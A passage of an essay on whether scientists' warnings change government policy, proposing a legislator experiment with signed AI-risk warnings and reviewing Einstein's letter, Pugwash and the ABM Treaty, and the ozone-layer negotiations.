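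The comparison between the signed and unsigned warnings matters most. If both raise cosponsorship equally, the argument is what persuades legislators, and the scientists' names add little. If only the signed warning raises it, the names matter. If the signed warning raises concern in the survey but leaves cosponsorship unchanged, it has changed legislators' opinions but not their behaviour. With more legislators, a fourth group that also learns how divided AI researchers are would be worth adding, because opponents will tell legislators about the division anyway.

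Legislators talk to each other, so a member who receives the signed warning may persuade a colleague in the comparison group. The difference between the groups would then understate the warning's effect. The researchers could measure this by sending the signed warning to a larger share of members in some chambers than in others. If comparison-group members cosponsor more often in chambers where more of their colleagues received it, the warning is spreading.

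The statement would have to be new, since legislators have had years to hear about the old ones. Its organisers could let the researchers deliver it on the day of publication, before most legislators had seen any coverage. The study would then measure the added effect of giving a statement directly to a legislator. To measure the effect of publicity, organisers would have to choose publication dates at random and compare what governments did in the weeks after those dates with what they did in the weeks that were not chosen. At the recent rate of about three statements a year, that would take decades.

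## What did historians find about earlier appeals by scientists?

An experiment on publicity would take decades, but some earlier appeals by scientists are already decades old. Governments have since opened some of their files, and scholars have debated their contents. Three of the best-known cases are Albert Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, and the warnings that preceded the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

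Only the manifesto closely resembles the statements on AI. The ozone researchers relied more on journal articles, testimony and official assessments than on any signed text. Einstein's letter was private, so it isn't evidence that open letters work.

### Einstein's letter and the $6,000

In the popular story, Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt led straight to the atomic bomb. TIME notes that only Einstein signed it and concludes, "Thus the Manhattan Project was born." DocsTeach's page for schools, *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, also credits the letter with launching the project.

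Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, drafted Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in the summer of 1939 to warn that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, took it to the White House on 11 October. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, part of a US Department of Energy history, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but Sachs came back for breakfast the next morning and convinced him. Nobody can separate the effect of Einstein's signature from that of Sachs's friendship, because Roosevelt got both at once.

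(OSTI also has Roosevelt waiting over two months to see Sachs "after receiving" the letter. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Sachs kept hold of it until the meeting. Szilard took the delay as a sign that the president wasn't taking the threat seriously, when he probably hadn't seen the letter.)

In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (19 October 1939), Roosevelt wrote that he had found the information "of such import that I have convened a Board" to investigate uranium. This comes close to a smoking gun for the claim that Einstein's letter produced the committee. Roosevelt might have thanked Einstein just to be polite, but politeness didn't require him to involve the army and navy.

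The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, puts the first funding at $6,000. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion. Einstein, who gets the credit for starting the project, evidently thought it was going too slowly. In April 1940 he wrote to Roosevelt again, asking for work "on a larger scale than hitherto", according to the text on Hypertextbook.

By early 1941, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), Roosevelt's Uranium Committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory, but that nobody was likely to build one soon. Its British equivalent, the MAUD Committee, concluded that a bomb would be much easier to make. According to *Einstein–Szilard letter* on Kris Yotam's wiki, physicists thought a chain reaction would take several tons of uranium when Einstein signed his letter, but seven months later a British calculation put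 the amount at under 10 kilograms, light enough for an aircraft to carry.

The MAUD Committee sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. In late 1941 he got the attention of Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Bush and his colleagues took the work away from the Uranium Committee, and by late 1942 the full Manhattan Project was under way. Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 without the British intervention. He adds that Roosevelt had heard about fission before seeing the letter, so he might have set up a similar committee without it.

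Others, such as the Nuclear Museum, still give Einstein more credit. The museum says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, because Roosevelt quickly set up his committee and the work moved from research to development in 1941. But the move to development followed the British findings, so it is better evidence for Oliphant's influence than for Einstein's. A stronger argument for Einstein is that in November 1939 the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for experiments, which gave Bush something to build on. But the committee may also have slowed the work by making it look as though somebody was already dealing with the matter.

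Einstein therefore gets less credit than he once did, but scientists as a group get just as much, because other scientists changed American policy in 1941 with a secret technical report that most of the public has never heard of.

The popular story lasted partly because the US government promoted it. Officials inserted Einstein's letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of how the bomb was made. The decision to build the bomb was easier to defend if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary. Anyone who relied on the government's 1945 account of its reasons in 1939 would have overestimated Einstein's influence.

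Historians established most of what happened from dates, budgets and the committee's own conclusions. That evidence can't show whether Roosevelt would have acted in 1940 if Einstein had never written. Wellerstein himself calls that sort of question "kind of" silly, because nobody can change one thing in history and know the result.

### From the manifesto to the missile treaty

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Einstein and other prominent scientists, calling for an end to the nuclear arms race. It inspired the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. Pugwash later won a Nobel Peace Prize.

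One of the boldest claims about Pugwash's influence comes from Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant. In a draft report to the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in September 1972, he named six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the test ban of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Evangelista (2023) quotes the report, from a Russian archive, in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*.

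Millionshchikov's document is much the same kind of evidence as the AI organisers' newsletters, even though it comes from an archive. He was telling his own academy that 15 years of meetings had been worthwhile, and he might have written that even if they had achieved nothing. His description of how Pugwash worked is more useful. He valued it because participants could "unofficially inform" the government bodies that dealt with these problems, which suggests that private access mattered more than public appeals.

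The manifesto can't have been the source of the idea of a test ban, because the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing in 1954. There is a better case that the Pugwash conferences had an influence, because they began in 1957, a year before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, stopped his country's tests in 1958. President Eisenhower joined him five months later. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, the halt in testing helped lead to the treaty of 1963.

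Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, used Russian archives and interviews to argue against the common view that such groups had negligible influence. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, found his case powerful and noted that he compared it with other explanations. But while working on the book, Evangelista told an interviewer that the archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). He also lists other pressures for arms control, including the cost of the arms race, fear of nuclear war and, mainly in the United States, popular protest. With so many pressures in the same direction, it is hard to say what the scientists added to the test ban.

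The ABM Treaty makes a better test because the argument for it was unusual. American scientists argued that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, were dangerous even though they sound purely defensive, because the other side would build more warheads to get past them. They added that in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first, since its defences would then face only a weakened reply. Several Soviet scientists doubted this at first, so a change in their views would be easy to notice.

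*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks each step of Evangelista's account. It finds no sign that the idea came from Pugwash, since the Americans already had it. The evidence that the Americans persuaded Soviet colleagues is strong. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the argument, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. They had an interest in thinking so, but there is a record of what he believed before and after. The Center for AI Safety has no such record to support its claim that its statement changed leaders' thinking.

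It is less clear what reached the Soviet leadership. Some of the scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader by then, but there is very little evidence of what they told him. The government did follow the discussions. Officials attended a Soviet–American meeting in December 1967, and one Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent who could have reported to the top. (Spying on one's own delegation is at least a way of hearing its arguments.)

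Nobody has settled why the leaders agreed to the treaty. The scientists may have convinced them that missile defences were dangerous. Or the leaders may have decided that the defences wouldn't work, so they would lose little by giving them up in return for an agreement with Washington. The case study treats these two explanations as about equally likely. Even if the first is right, American officials could have made the same argument during the negotiations. If there was, to use an invented figure, a 60 per cent chance that the leaders would not have accepted that argument without their own scientists, the chance that Pugwash made the difference is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. This is the standard example of this kind of unofficial diplomacy, and a commenter on the study reasonably asked how even odds could support calling it a "big win".

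So Millionshchikov's six treaties look too generous, and the sceptics' verdict of negligible influence looks too harsh.

In the United States, experts had little need for a separate channel to the government because many of them joined it. Evangelista lists Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy among the participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Bundy soon became President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Kissinger later negotiated with Moscow for President Nixon. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Emanuel Adler argued that national communities of experts like this one were central to spreading the idea of arms control.

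The manifesto mattered mostly because it led to the conferences. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. They got to know each other at the conferences and did much of the persuading later, in smaller meetings. The closest equivalent in AI is not the extinction statement but the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. But Evangelista points out that unofficial contacts between Chinese and Americans are already extensive, so meetings between their scientists are less unusual. He also leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet scientists had.

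### Who moved governments on ozone?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. British scientists reported a "hole" in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. This sequence looks like a simple case of officials acting on scientists' warnings.

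Peter Haas gave the best-known scholarly version of this account in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He credited an *epistemic community*, his term for a network of specialists who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, which values are at stake and what policy they want. (The pause letter's signatories would not qualify, since many of them neither shared the fears it expressed nor supported its request.) The community's members affected the treaty's timing and strictness by persuading individuals and by gaining control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Most importantly, in Haas's view, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the choices facing everyone else.

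Haas conducted more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990 and used files from the UN Environment Programme and the US State Department. This gave him better evidence within three years of the treaty than anyone has yet published about the AI statements.

But his idea of a community can include the policymakers it is supposed to have influenced. The list in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* includes Molina, Rowland and Robert Watson of NASA, but also two State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. If he belongs to the community, it influenced the American position almost by definition, and the interesting question is who persuaded him. The same problem arises with Biden's executive order if RAND's staff are counted as scientists.

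Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, drew attention to "knowledge brokers", the intermediaries between researchers and politicians. According to a review, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, she thought Haas's approach was incomplete because knowledge and power affect each other. Governments and companies with interests to protect could use the science selectively. For example, Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that American CFC producers reconsidered their opposition to controls from 1986, while European producers kept citing scientific uncertainty. Both could read the same papers, so the science alone can't explain the difference.

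Grundmann's explanation is commercial. The United States had partly banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and American producers complained that this gave their European competitors an unfair advantage. An international treaty would remove that advantage. But Rowland had been an early advocate of the spray-can ban, so the producers' interest in a treaty resulted partly from a scientist's advocacy a decade earlier. The commercial explanation therefore doesn't rule out the influence of scientific advice.

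Grundmann also disputes the claim that scientists succeeded by speaking with one voice. The Ozone Trends Panel's report, perhaps the most important on long-term depletion, came out in 1988, a year too late to have caused the treaty. This objection doesn't apply to a joint assessment from 1986, which Watson organised because six separate reports were in circulation and industry was exploiting their differences.

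An earlier paper, *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002), accepts that governments used the joint assessments to justify controls but doubts that the assessments were the driving force. It gives much more weight to public concern, which some scientists had helped to create by campaigning openly. Benedick, the American negotiator, recalled that American environmentalists were so successful in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. Such a complaint is good evidence that the campaign was working, although a copy of it would be better evidence than Benedick's memory. If Grundmann is right, scientists who sign letters and give interviews may do more to change AI policy than those who write the International AI Safety Report.

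DuPont changed its position in 1986 and supported international limits on the growth of CFC emissions. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that this change alone broke the industry's united front. The company had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, and it revived that research in 1986, before there was a treaty. Many observers suspected that it hoped to sell the replacements.

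Still, Falkner says industry leaders changed in response to growing scientific evidence. DuPont's decision may therefore have been one of the steps by which scientists influenced the treaty, as Haas believed. Its managers' messages to each other in 1985 and 1986 would be the best evidence of their reasons. It also helped that five companies dominated world production and that cheap substitutes were becoming available. This fits the pattern among the AI requests, where the cheap ones did best.

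The negotiations offer some support for the idea that bold requests help milder ones succeed. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, reports Patrick Szell's observation that activists could open with extreme demands, retreat, and still end up with much tighter controls. Their opponents couldn't open with anything weaker than the existing rules. But these were bargaining positions in a single negotiation, and the people who asked for an AI pause weren't bargaining with anyone.

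Later scholars mostly give the joint assessments less credit than early accounts did. They still see a role for scientists, but disagree on how much weight to give companies or public opinion.

### The appeals that nobody remembers

Decades of hindsight have not settled how much scientists influenced these treaties. Fifty years after the ABM Treaty, the main obstacle is still the lack of evidence about what Soviet scientists told their leaders. Scholars were still arguing about the ozone case in 2018, 31 years after the Montreal Protocol, even though participants had talked freely and Haas had seen official files. They disagree about how to weigh causes that depended on each other. When governments open their files on AI, researchers should be able to establish who proposed a clause and when, but they may still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

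The three cases are also a biased sample, because people remember famous appeals partly for what followed them. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt four times. In the last letter, in 1945, he urged the president to meet scientists and discuss what the atomic bomb would mean for the world. According to the University of Washington Information School, the letter was still on Roosevelt's desk, unread, when he died that April. Hardly anyone has heard of it, although it had the same author and intended reader as the famous letter and its subject was at least as important.

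Including a few failures, like that last letter, doesn't remove the bias. As a made-up example, suppose governments do what scientists ask after 10 of 100 appeals. If historians write about eight of those 10 and only nine of the other 90, nearly half of the appeals they cover will seem to have worked, compared with 10% of all appeals.

When a commenter objected that the Pugwash case study was about a hand-picked success, its author replied that the aim was to find out how much such meetings can achieve at best, since a few big successes may account for most of their value. That is a sensible question for a donor who can afford many failures, but answering it doesn't show how often appeals work. Measuring that would require a list of appeals chosen without regard to their results. The comments also included a suggestion to list every major dialogue of this kind. Someone could make such a list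 of the AI statements now, before it becomes clear which ones people will remember.
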